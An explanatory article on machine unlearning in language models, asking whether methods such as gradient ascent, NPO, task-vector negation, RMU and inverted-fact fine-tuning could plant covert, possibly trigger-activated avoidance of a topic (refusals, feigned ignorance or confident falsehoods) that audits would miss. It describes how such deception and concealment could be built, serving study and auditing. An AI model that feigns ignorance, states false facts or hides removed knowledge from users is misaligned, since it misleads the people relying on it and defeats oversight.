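# Can machine unlearning be used to plant covert avoidance in language models, and could an audit tell?

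## What is unlearning, and how could it be used to steer a model covertly?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in it to about 2016 and to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to demand that companies delete their personal data. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but the row may still influence a model that has already trained on it. Developers of large language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots, now also want models to stop reproducing copyrighted books and to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen.

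Unlearning methods work on any topic for which the user supplies examples. A company could secretly use them to make a model avoid discussing the faults of one firm's product. How realistic that is, and whether an auditor could notice, depends on how models learn.

### How a language model learns

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It calculates each prediction from the input text and its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training sets the weights. A training program feeds the model a passage and checks how much probability the model gave to the words that actually followed. It turns the result into a single number, the training loss, which is high when those words got a low probability. The program then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves all the weights a little, and goes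 on to the next passage.

Developers first do this on a very large general collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller set of examples, chosen for a purpose, such as teaching the model to answer questions politely. Many unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning.

The calculation runs through a stack of layers, and each layer passes on a list of intermediate numbers called activations. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but the activations change with every input, so researchers can use them to study how the model processes a particular question.

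In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) write that training spreads knowledge across a great many weights and entangles individual facts with one another. A change aimed at one fact can therefore disturb others. For the same reason, an auditor cannot tell which topics are missing by reading the weights.

### Retraining as the standard

The surest way to get a model that behaves as if it had never seen some data is to train a new one without that data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) bases its definition of unlearning on this idea. Let D be the full training data and F the forget set, the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. The rest of D is the retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Because training involves random choices, the same data can yield slightly different models, so the definition compares probability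 distributions over models instead of single models. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and every F inside it, the unlearned model has the same distribution as a model retrained on D without F. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance.

One popular way to express that tolerance comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how far one person's data can affect a result. It requires, for every set S of possible outcomes, that

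P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact.

Exact unlearning takes too much computation for large models. Bogen and colleagues point out that thousands of people might each file a deletion request, and each request would require another full training run unless the company handled them in batches. Some designs split the training data into parts and save intermediate versions of the model, so that a deletion means repeating only some of the training. Shankar and colleagues judge the overhead of such designs prohibitive for language models. In practice, developers adjust the model they already have.

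### The general objective

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the usual problem as a search for the weights θ that minimise a sum of two losses:

[average of ℓ(y_f | x; θ) over the forget set] + λ × [average of ℓ(y | x; θ) over the retain set]

Here x is an input, such as a question, and ℓ is the prediction loss for a given response to it. In the forget term, y_f is the response the developer wants after unlearning. In the retain term, y is the ordinary response the model should keep giving. The number λ, which is zero or more, sets how much the retain term counts. When λ is zero, nothing in the formula protects the model's other abilities. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional third term that penalises moving the weights far from their original values.

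The developer can choose any target response y_f, such as a refusal, an empty answer, "I don't know" or a substitute fact. For example, Liu and colleagues describe an experiment on the Harry Potter books in which researchers replaced "Quidditch" with "Skyball". Some methods specify no target response and only push the model away from its old one.

Whoever chooses the forget set and the retain set decides what the model will avoid, even if the accompanying documents describe it differently. The forget set need not come from the training data, since a developer may write or generate examples that stand for a general concept. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, built a benchmark of songs and books that a model should stop reproducing. When they chose the forget data with the evaluation in view, they suppressed the requested passages almost completely, but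 they also damaged content that nobody had asked them to touch. The retain set should cover every fact outside the target, but there are far too many to list, so the examples it does include in effect mark where forgetting stops. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, conclude that the retain set defines the effective forget set.

### Removal and suppression

A model that no longer answers questions about a topic may have lost the knowledge from its weights (removal), or may still hold it there without showing it (suppression).

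Bogen and colleagues treat removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs as separate goals that need separate methods and may be treated differently in law. If a developer retrains a model without a scientific paper on designing novel viruses, the paper no longer influences the model, but the model may still infer similar content from the rest of its training data. An output filter blocks the content but leaves the weights unchanged. Most methods for generative models aim at suppression. One practical reason, according to *SoK* (2025), is that true removal often means modifying all the weights, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful. Shankar and colleagues add a level in between, where the internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but still present, and they find that none of the methods they review achieves true forgetting.

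Yoon and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model, and would call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. The distinction matters for auditing because many benchmarks score a method by whether the model fails to produce a reference answer. A model that refuses everything on the topic passes easily, even though a retrained model might have given a partly correct reply. Most of the literature uses the word more loosely, and the loose sense is enough for covert steering, since suppression can make a subject disappear from a model's answers.

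### What makes a removal legitimate

Developers have legitimate reasons to use unlearning, including safety, privacy law and copyright. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) discusses knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or exploit software flaws, though much of it also has beneficial uses. On privacy, Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, as Xu and colleagues recount, although OpenAI later challenged the fine successfully in court. On copyright, several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their work.

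A removal is legitimate when someone with the authority to do so has approved it, the developer has disclosed it, and its effects stay within the declared scope, meaning the list of topics or data that the developer says it has removed. A good reason alone is not enough. Xu and colleagues distinguish the requester who asks for the removal, the authorising party that approves it and the operator that carries it out, though one party may hold several of these roles. Their formal description of a request has seven entries, including the target, the authority behind the request, the parts of the system it covers and the period over which the removal must hold. Only the target enters the loss minimised in training, which has no symbol for authority or disclosure. In their test for a successful removal, they also assume that the request was proper.

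The forget set may not match the declared scope. The scope is a sentence in a document, the forget set is a file of examples, and nothing in the training ensures that they agree. Even an honest developer has to guess whether the two match. Bogen and colleagues observe that there is no obvious way to turn an open-ended idea such as "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" into a definite task for an algorithm, and "hazardous virology" has similarly unclear boundaries.

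Retraining a model from scratch doesn't prevent covert steering. Someone could delete every report of a product's faults from the training data and train a new model on the rest. This would satisfy the definition of exact unlearning, because that definition allows any forget set.

### Planted avoidance

Planted avoidance is a targeted, undisclosed tendency to refuse, feign ignorance or answer falsely on a topic. For example, a supplier might deliver a language model and truthfully say that it has removed hazardous virology knowledge, without disclosing that it has also made the model avoid discussing known faults in one firm's product. A customer who tests the model on virology would get no useful answer, as the supplier promised.

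A customer who asks about the product could get one of three responses. The model may refuse, perhaps saying that it does not comment on individual products. It may reply that it has no information about defects. Or it may state confidently that the product has none. The customer can at least see from a refusal that something is missing, and can look elsewhere. Apparent ignorance is hard to tell from the ordinary gaps in any model's knowledge. A confident falsehood gives no warning, though anyone who already knows about the defects can catch it.

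Developers already make the choices of y_f that produce each of these responses, so no new technique is needed. Some models that anyone can download behave in much the same way. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that models from Chinese developers often "refuse, deflect, or assert false claims" on politically sensitive subjects. Unlearning can also target material that is neither hazardous nor private. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) reports that existing unlearning objectives can make a model less likely to reproduce a chosen narrative. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) reports that researchers have already repurposed unlearning algorithms to build test models that feign ignorance of a topic.

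The avoidance may be constant or conditional. Conditional avoidance would use a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, sets it off. Shankar and colleagues describe the usual case, in which someone contaminates the training data so that the trigger reliably produces a harmful response. With a backdoor, the supplier's model might discuss the product's faults freely in most conversations and avoid them only when a certain phrase appears. An auditor could then ask about the right product without using the phrase and see nothing wrong. Direct questions reveal constant avoidance far more readily, and the auditor's main difficulty is guessing which of many possible topics to ask about.

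### Who could cause it

A model's developer has the most power to plant avoidance because it controls the weights, the forget set, the retain set and the public statement of what it has removed. It might do this to protect a business partner or one of its own products.

A supplier of model components could also steer a model covertly, because few companies build every part of an AI system themselves. A company may start from another firm's model, or attach an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. Xu and colleagues count adapters among the places where knowledge can be stored and unlearning can be applied. An adapter sold as a virology safeguard could therefore have a second, undeclared effect. The company that installs it may be the first to be deceived, and may repeat the virology claim to its own customers in good faith.

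The person who files removal requests has much less control. They cannot access the weights or influence the training except through a channel that the developer opened for privacy or copyright complaints. Still, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes these requests as a security-critical interface when users supply their own forget sets, and warns that inspecting the submitted examples may not be enough to expose a hidden attack. Malicious requests would also arrive mixed with ordinary ones, and *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) finds that the honest requests could either add to the damage or reduce it. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that valid requests about other things can damage a model's knowledge of, for example, a commercial brand, so the requester does not need to name the real target.

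The customer in the example might get the same evasive answer in all three cases, but an auditor would have to look for the cause in different places. A dishonest developer holds the evidence and has a strong reason to withhold it. A developer that bought a tampered component may willingly share its files, but they would contain nothing about the product. If the damage came through removal requests, the files might show a series of approved and correctly executed deletions, none of which mentions the product.

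## How do the three main methods make a model avoid a topic?

The three main unlearning methods act at different points in how a model produces an answer. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of chosen answers. Task-vector negation does arithmetic on the weights without referring to individual answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) alters the model's activations when it processes text about the topic. These differences affect what users get when they later ask about the topic, which can range from a string of repeated symbols to a fluent, false reply.

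### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss, a procedure called gradient descent. Gradient ascent moves them the opposite way on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

L_GA(θ) = average of log P_θ(y | x) over the forget set

where P_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the original answer y when the input is x. The loss falls as the original answer becomes less likely. The idea is that descent taught the model the answer, so ascent should roughly undo the lesson.

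Gradient ascent is unstable because its training steps push harder as the model forgets. To choose its next word, a model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the model gives probability p to the word that comes next in the training text, a training step changes that word's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Gradient descent raises the score, so p rises and the changes shrink as the model learns. Gradient ascent lowers the score by the same amount, so p falls and the changes grow. When p has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, 1 − p has risen from 0.1 to 0.9, and it then approaches 1 and stays there.

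Suppose each step lowers the word's score by exactly the size of the push, while the other scores stay the same. Once the probability is down to one in a million, another hundred steps take it below 10^-49. No user would notice the difference, but those steps keep changing weights that the model uses for everything else. Training has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit.

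Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. A developer can stop early, but the right moment varied from case to case, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern.

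Gradient ascent did no better on real facts. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to remove 40 facts about the world from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Before unlearning, the model's answers to factual questions scored 0.82 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers. Afterwards, the model scored zero on both the facts to remove and the facts to keep. With a retain term in the loss, it scored 0.62 on the facts to keep but still scored 0.30 on the facts to remove.

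Gradient ascent also lowers the probability of every word in the forget set, including words unrelated to the topic. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) give the example of a passage in which Harry introduces himself with "My name is". Training the model not to predict "Harry" there would damage its understanding of "my name is" and do little to its knowledge of the books. In a sentence about Harry's two best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" would make "Hermione" the most likely word.

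### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the direction of gradient ascent but makes the push fade. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training a model on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. In unlearning, the forget set supplies the rejected response and nothing supplies a preferred one, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred half of the formula. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to the original answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The loss is

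L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Each example then pushes on the weights exactly as it would under gradient ascent, multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods make the same update. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.77 when r has fallen to 0.01, and about 0.18 when r has fallen to 10^-10. An r of 10^-10 is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. A twenty-word answer reaches that r when each word is about a third as likely as before. At r = 10^-49, the multiplier is about 0.00003, while gradient ascent would still be at full strength.

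β therefore sets how soon the updates shrink. As β falls toward zero, the multiplier stays near 1 for longer and NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

On TOFU, a statistical test measured forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the chosen authors. A p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only the NPO variants passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. That model's answers about the forgotten authors were fluent and had the same form as the original answers, but their facts were wrong.

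The researchers were surprised to find that giving the retain term more weight improved forgetting, up to a point. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the patterns of a normal answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model puts other content into a familiar sentence. If they are right, a model can learn to answer falsely on a topic even if nobody wrote false answers for it to learn from.

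### Subtracting a task vector

Task-vector negation begins by strengthening the behaviour that the developer wants to weaken. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples of it and records how the weights changed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this record a task vector:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_original

They then move the original weights the opposite way:

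θ_new = θ_original − λτ

Here λ is a positive number that sets how much of the task vector to subtract. It is unrelated to the λ that weights the retain term in the general objective. If a model has only two weights, 2.0 and 1.0, and fine-tuning changes them to 2.5 and 0.4, the task vector is (0.5, −0.6). Subtracting all of it (λ = 1) from the original weights gives 1.5 and 1.6, and subtracting half (λ = 0.5) gives 1.75 and 1.3. A real model has billions of weights, but the calculation is the same for each.

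In the original experiment on text, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, on highly toxic online comments. This raised the share of toxic passages in its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing. Gradient ascent removed toxic passages entirely, but perplexity rose above ten billion, so the model no longer produced usable language.

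The method is now part of a wider practice of steering models by arithmetic on their weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists toxic language, demographic biases and restricted domain knowledge among the things developers can weaken by subtraction. It also warns that weights interact in complicated ways, so adding or subtracting vectors can produce unexpected behaviour.

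*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction did not effectively reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B. The toxic vector overlapped with the vectors for unrelated tasks, so removing it damaged other abilities. The researchers compared it with the vectors from seven other fine-tuned models, some trained on physics books or Roman novels, and took out the parts they had in common. Subtracting only the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on reasoning and general knowledge. A vector made from complaints about one product would probably have the same problem, since much of what the model learned from fine-tuning would concern complaints in general.

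A developer can apply a task vector without the training examples or any further training, so developers can reuse one another's work. For one experiment, Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. But a developer may also subtract a vector without having seen the data behind it, and would have no easy way to know if somebody had tampered with the vector.

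### Redirecting the activations

RMU works inside the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it together with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

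L_RMU(θ) = average of ‖h_θ(x_f) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_original(x_r)‖² over the retain set

In this formula, h(x) is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the model reads the text x. The vertical bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two lists. u is a random vector of length 1, c sets how long the target is, and α sets how much the retain term counts.

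The forget term measures how far the activations on forget-set text are from the target c·u. Suppose the layer has only two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A forget-set passage that produces the activations (1, −2) contributes 5² + 10² = 125 to the loss, and training will move its activations towards the target. The retain term compares the model's activations on retain-set text with those of a frozen copy of the original. If a retain-set passage used to produce (3, 1) and now produces (3.1, 0.8), it contributes only 0.05. Training therefore changes the activations a great deal on forget-set text and very little on retain-set text, and the loss doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

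After successful training, the later layers receive almost the same vector whatever the forget-set passage was about. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues show mathematically that this makes next-word scores more random and the model less confident, so it produces nonsense or wrong answers. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) treats words from the forget set as backdoor triggers, because a single one in a harmless question can cause the same disruption.

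RMU may change the model more than necessary. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes PINT, which removes only the statistical link between the activations on a passage and the word that follows it. The paper shows mathematically that when the RMU forget loss is small, this link must also be weak. RMU therefore achieves PINT's aim, but it does so by collapsing all the differences in activations between forget-set passages, including those unrelated to the next word.

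The target vector is random, but it has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a close variant of RMU on Zephyr-7B, an open model that initially answered 54.4% of the WMDP biology and computer-security questions correctly. With one fixed random vector, the score fell to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With a new vector at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, because the updates pushed the activations in different directions and cancelled out.

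If the target's size, c, is smaller than the usual size of the activations at the chosen layer, the forget term fails to converge and the model forgets less. Ordinary RMU therefore works poorly in the middle and later layers of the models that Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues studied. Their version, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the size of the activations and works at most layers.

### Choosing where the activations go

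If almost any direction works for forgetting, a developer can choose one that also serves another purpose. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* chose its direction by computing the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a subject and those for "You are an expert at" it. It then pushed the activations for hazardous text in the novice direction. Later versions used a random vector, which is simpler.

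In 2026 researchers went back to chosen targets, partly to stop unlearned models from producing nonsense. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) introduces a method called ReVa, which starts with a model already unlearned with RMU. ReVa computes a refusal vector r from the model's activations on 20 prompts that it declined to answer, then trains the model again with r in place of the random u. After RMU alone, the model refused or said it did not know on 1.4% of open questions about hazardous biology. After ReVa, it did so on about 61%, and it kept refusing after a follow-up question on 45% of all the questions.

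*Nullify* (2026) computes a similar direction without any training. For each question in the forget set, the method records the model's activations with the question followed by the memorised answer, and again with it followed by an admission of ignorance. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction from answering towards "I don't know". The method then adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model is running. The weights don't change, so comparing the weight file with the original would not reveal the intervention.

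*Beyond forgetting* goes furthest in using the target to control the model's behaviour. Its method finds a direction for a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, by training a simple classifier to separate the activations for two contrasting groups of prompts. It then pushes the activations on forget-set text along that direction. The researchers expected the model to both lose the hazardous knowledge and pick up a behaviour related to the concept.

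This happened in several tests, including one on film reviews. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B labelled 13.3% of negative reviews as positive. After unlearning with a random target, it mislabelled 16.8%, and with a positive-sentiment target, 44.9%. The positive-sentiment target also reduced the WMDP score to 26.5%, almost as low as with the random target. An auditor who checked only the hazardous questions would have seen a successful removal and missed the change in how the model judges reviews.

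However, the side effects were often crude. With a refusal target, the share of harmless instructions that Llama-3-8B refused rose from 3.8% to 100%, which any user would notice. In another experiment, suppressing the truthfulness direction instead of adding to it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on one test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 26.1%, but also lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by more than six points. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues did not try to confine the new behaviour to one undisclosed topic in any of these experiments. They describe the effect as a hidden risk if misused, and recommend that developers document the forget set, the retain set and the target concept for review. They add that their results do not prove that a developer can reliably control arbitrary concepts.

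### Training on a substitute answer

Developers who want a particular reply can also train the model directly to give it. Eldan and Russinovich did this in 2023 to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels. For every word position in the books, they estimated what a model that had never read them would predict, then trained Llama to predict that.

They obtained these generic predictions in two ways. The first resembles task-vector negation, applied to word scores instead of weights. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it more likely to bring up Harry Potter. Let v_original be the original model's scores for the next word and v_reinforced the scores of the copy. The generic scores are

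v_generic = v_original − α × max(0, v_reinforced − v_original)

where α is a positive number. Words whose scores rose with extra training are specific to the books, so the formula marks them down and leaves the others alone. This was not enough where the original model was already almost certain of the answer. For the second part, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the novels, with an ordinary replacement for each. "Hogwarts", for instance, became "Mystic Academy". They put the replacements into the text, recorded what the model predicted next, and trained it to make the same predictions when it read the original text.

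The fine-tuning took about one hour on a single graphics processor, while pretraining Llama-2-7B took more than 184,000 processor-hours. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model replied that he "is a British actor, writer, and director". A person who had never heard of the novels would have had no reason to doubt this. The model also completed a sentence about his two best friends with a talking cat and a dragon. Scores on seven common benchmarks changed little, with the largest drop from 0.439 to 0.416.

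Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MEOW*, made substitution a general goal. They distinguish hard unlearning, in which the model refuses, gives a stock reply or writes nonsense, from soft unlearning, in which it gives an answer that is "incorrect but understandable". They prefer soft unlearning because constant refusals would make a general chatbot worse to use.

This method first uses a separate language model to write several inverted facts, or answers that contradict the true one, for each fact in the forget set. A score called MEMO then measures how strongly the model being unlearned has memorised each candidate, based on how much the model's continuation of the beginning of the text overlaps with the rest. Finally, the method selects the candidates with the highest or the lowest scores and fine-tunes the model on them with ordinary gradient descent. It needs no retain set, and it has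 no runaway loss because it only makes chosen text more likely.

On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, MEOW scored 0.99, 0.87 and 0.63 on the test of forgetting when removing 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. General ability fell from 0.62 to between 0.51 and 0.54. Gradient ascent scored 0.40, 0.05 and 0.00 on the same tasks, and at 10% it reduced general ability to zero.

*From Evasion to Concealment* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents the method, argues that refusals "can give the impression of deliberate information suppression" and so lead attackers to look for the hidden answer. Inverted facts avoid this by concealing that anything was removed. The purpose is legitimate, since a hospital that removes a patient's record does not want to reveal that there was one. But a supplier could use the same concealment to hide a product's faults from its customers.

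The usual way of measuring success also favours substitution. The retrained model that TOFU uses as its standard tends to make something up when asked about an author who was not in its training data. MEOW explains that DPO training towards "I don't know" scores badly because the resulting replies do not resemble those of the retrained model. A developer who optimises for such a benchmark will therefore move away from "I don't know", the one reply that would warn the user.

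### What the user sees

The experiments give the following picture of how a model responds on a forgotten topic.

| Method | What the developer specifies | What a user tends to get | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | An answer to make less likely | Repeated words or gibberish | Zhang and colleagues |
| NPO with a retain term | An answer to make less likely, with a push that fades | Fluent wrong answers about fictional authors | Zhang and colleagues |
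| Task-vector negation | A behaviour to weaken | Fluent text with less of the behaviour | Ilharco and colleagues |
| RMU with a random target | A random direction for the activations | Nonsense or wrong answers | Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues |
| RMU followed by ReVa | The direction of refusal | Refusals on most questions | Gu, Du and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | The reply itself | "I don't know", though the model can often still pick the right answer from a list | Gu, Du and colleagues |
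| Fine-tuning on inverted facts | The reply itself | Plausible false answers | Gu, Huang and colleagues |

The result depends on the topic as well as the method. On hazardous biology, Gu, Du and colleagues found that NPO produced repeated tokens instead of the fluent errors seen on TOFU. One of their examples is about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because it raised the risk of heart disease. When asked about Vioxx, a model unlearned with NPO produced repeated tokens, while one unlearned with RMU made up a description of the drug.

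A model can also appear to admit ignorance by accident. The same researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, and models trained with gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often. The researchers then replaced that option's text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, and the models kept choosing it. When the order of the options was shuffled, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. Training had made the model avoid the first four letters, which left the fifth. An auditor who kept the options in a fixed order would have mistaken this habit for honest uncertainty.

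Refusals can be just as shallow. After RMU, the researchers fine-tuned a model to say "I don't know", and it did so on 63% of the questions. When they asked a second time, it declined both times on only 26%. Repeating a question takes little effort and may expose avoidance that a developer added by fine-tuning on a stock reply. It would work less well against a method like ReVa, and it would not expose a model that gives the same false answer twice.

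Gu, Du and colleagues regard substitution as dishonest and think made-up facts mislead users more than an open statement of uncertainty does. The MEOW researchers want the model to avoid revealing that it is hiding anything. When someone has a legitimate secret to protect, a developer has to choose between these aims. Whoever plants avoidance gains only from concealment, so they don't face this choice. The crudest methods suit them badly, because a model that writes gibberish about one firm's product draws attention to it. Research to make unlearned models more pleasant to use has been removing this giveaway.

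### Is the target arbitrary?

Like the general objective, these methods have no term for danger, privacy or copyright, so anyone can use the same code to remove a different topic by replacing the forget set.

Standard benchmarks already do this with harmless material. TOFU tests the removal of information about invented writers. MUSE, another common benchmark, has separate parts on books and news. Li, Wang and colleagues removed facts about real authors and the wider world, and the contents of invented sales and employment contracts. They describe unlearning as a special case of knowledge editing, which developers use to correct or update single facts in a model. Editing trains the model to give a new answer to a question, and if that answer is a refusal, the same procedure counts as unlearning. In their example, a model asked who the president of the United States is apologises and says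 it cannot provide that knowledge. An editing method called WISE lowered the answer score on 40 such facts from 0.82 to 0.28, while the score on the facts to keep was 0.76.

The researchers also had the model write its own refusal for each question, so that the reply would mention the subject and sound trustworthy. As with MEOW, the aim was to improve the model for its users, but the procedure is the same whatever the reason for removing a fact.

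Some topics are harder to remove cleanly than others. In the experiments of Li, Wang and colleagues, gradient ascent destroyed Llama-2-7B's answers about all the real-world facts, which the model had learned in pretraining. On the contracts, which they had taught the same model shortly before unlearning, it cut the score on the forget set to 0.16 but left a score of 0.69 on the rest. The two tests differ in other ways too, but they suggest caution about results on TOFU, because there too the model has only just learned the facts.

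Novels may also be an unusually easy case. They are full of invented names that occur almost nowhere else, and Eldan and Russinovich expected their technique to have more trouble with non-fiction and textbooks. Gu, Du and colleagues likewise think substitution does not extend naturally from single named entities to broad fields such as biology. RMU does work on such fields, but *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that it also greatly reduced performance on the most closely related legitimate subjects, virology and computer security. The researchers did not try to unlearn hazardous chemistry, because they were less sure the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

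A product's faults are harder to separate from other topics than a novel is, but easier than a field of science. The brand name is as distinctive as "Hogwarts", so the model can easily learn to respond differently to questions that contain it. But the faults involve words and facts that apply to many other products, so a supplier that tried to hide the battery fires in one firm's phones might also make the model vague or wrong about battery fires in general.

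## What does unlearning change besides its target?

Unlearning can worsen a model's answers to questions outside the forgotten topic. Sometimes this happens when a question contains just one word from the forget set, and sometimes the model gets worse at a whole related subject. Such side effects could reveal planted avoidance, but unlearning done for legitimate reasons causes them too.

### One word in an unrelated question

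In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) unlearned hazardous biology and computer security from Zephyr-7B and tested it on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. In each multiple-choice question, they replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. One question, for instance, asks what happens when a lesion compresses the facial nerve, and the right answer, paralysis of the facial muscles, was still among the choices. The change should have made the questions easier, if anything, and the original model's score did rise slightly, from 58.4% to 59.8%.

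On the unaltered questions, the unlearned models still did almost as well as the original, scoring 56.8% after RMU and 55.8% after NPO with a retain term. When the name of the virus appeared among the options, these scores fell to 47.3% and 29.4%. Across the nine methods tested, the three that misdirect activations scored on average 23% below the original model on the altered questions, and the six based on NPO or DPO scored 43% below it (as a share of the original score, not in percentage points). The lowest score, from a version of DPO trained towards "I don't know", was 24.9%, no better than guessing. Other models had the same weakness. After RMU, Llama-3-8B scored 60.3% on unaltered questions and 34.4% on altered ones.

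Phrases lowered scores more when they were close in meaning to the forget-set documents they came from. The RMU model also scored lower with longer phrases, dropping from 52.7% with two-word phrases to 41.8% with sixteen-word phrases.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, ran a similar test on the same model, and their results only partly agree. They also found RMU fragile, with its score falling from 61.0% to 49.7%. But scores rose slightly after gradient ascent (from 57.8% to 58.5%) and after NPO with a retain term. They attribute the rises to these methods making forget-set terms so improbable that the model easily rules out the false option. Neither paper accounts for the disagreement. Hu and colleagues drew their terms at random from a list, while Dang and colleagues used one very frequent term or phrases typical of the forget set, which may have been more disruptive. The evidence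 of fragility is therefore firmer for RMU than for NPO.

Hu and colleagues also put two questions in one prompt, such as one about Harry Potter, which the model should have forgotten, followed by one about another fantasy series. After gradient ascent, the model's answers reproduced 31% of the original model's answer when asked only the second question, and 14% when asked both. The other methods they tried showed similar drops. They don't report this score for the original model on the joined questions, so part of the drop may come from having two questions to answer.

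### Unlearning as a backdoor attack

Dang and colleagues explain this fragility by comparing unlearning with planting a backdoor. An attacker who plants a backdoor alters some of the training examples. If an example consists of an input x and its correct output y, the attacker replaces it with

(T(x), Ω(y))

where T inserts the trigger into the input and Ω substitutes the output that the attacker wants. The model learns its normal task from the untouched examples and the attacker's rule from the altered ones.

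The forget step in RMU has the same form, but it works on activations. Forget-set texts replace the altered examples. T leaves these texts unchanged because they already contain the trigger words, and Ω replaces the normal activations with the target vector c·u. Training therefore ties forget-set words to the target. When one of those words appears in a harmless question, it shifts the activations away from their normal values, and the model gives a wrong or nonsensical answer.

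NPO has no target vector, so the comparison needs another step. Dang and colleagues calculate what happens to the loss on the original answer when small random noise with variance μ disturbs the activations. On average the loss rises by about

(μ/2) × Tr(H)

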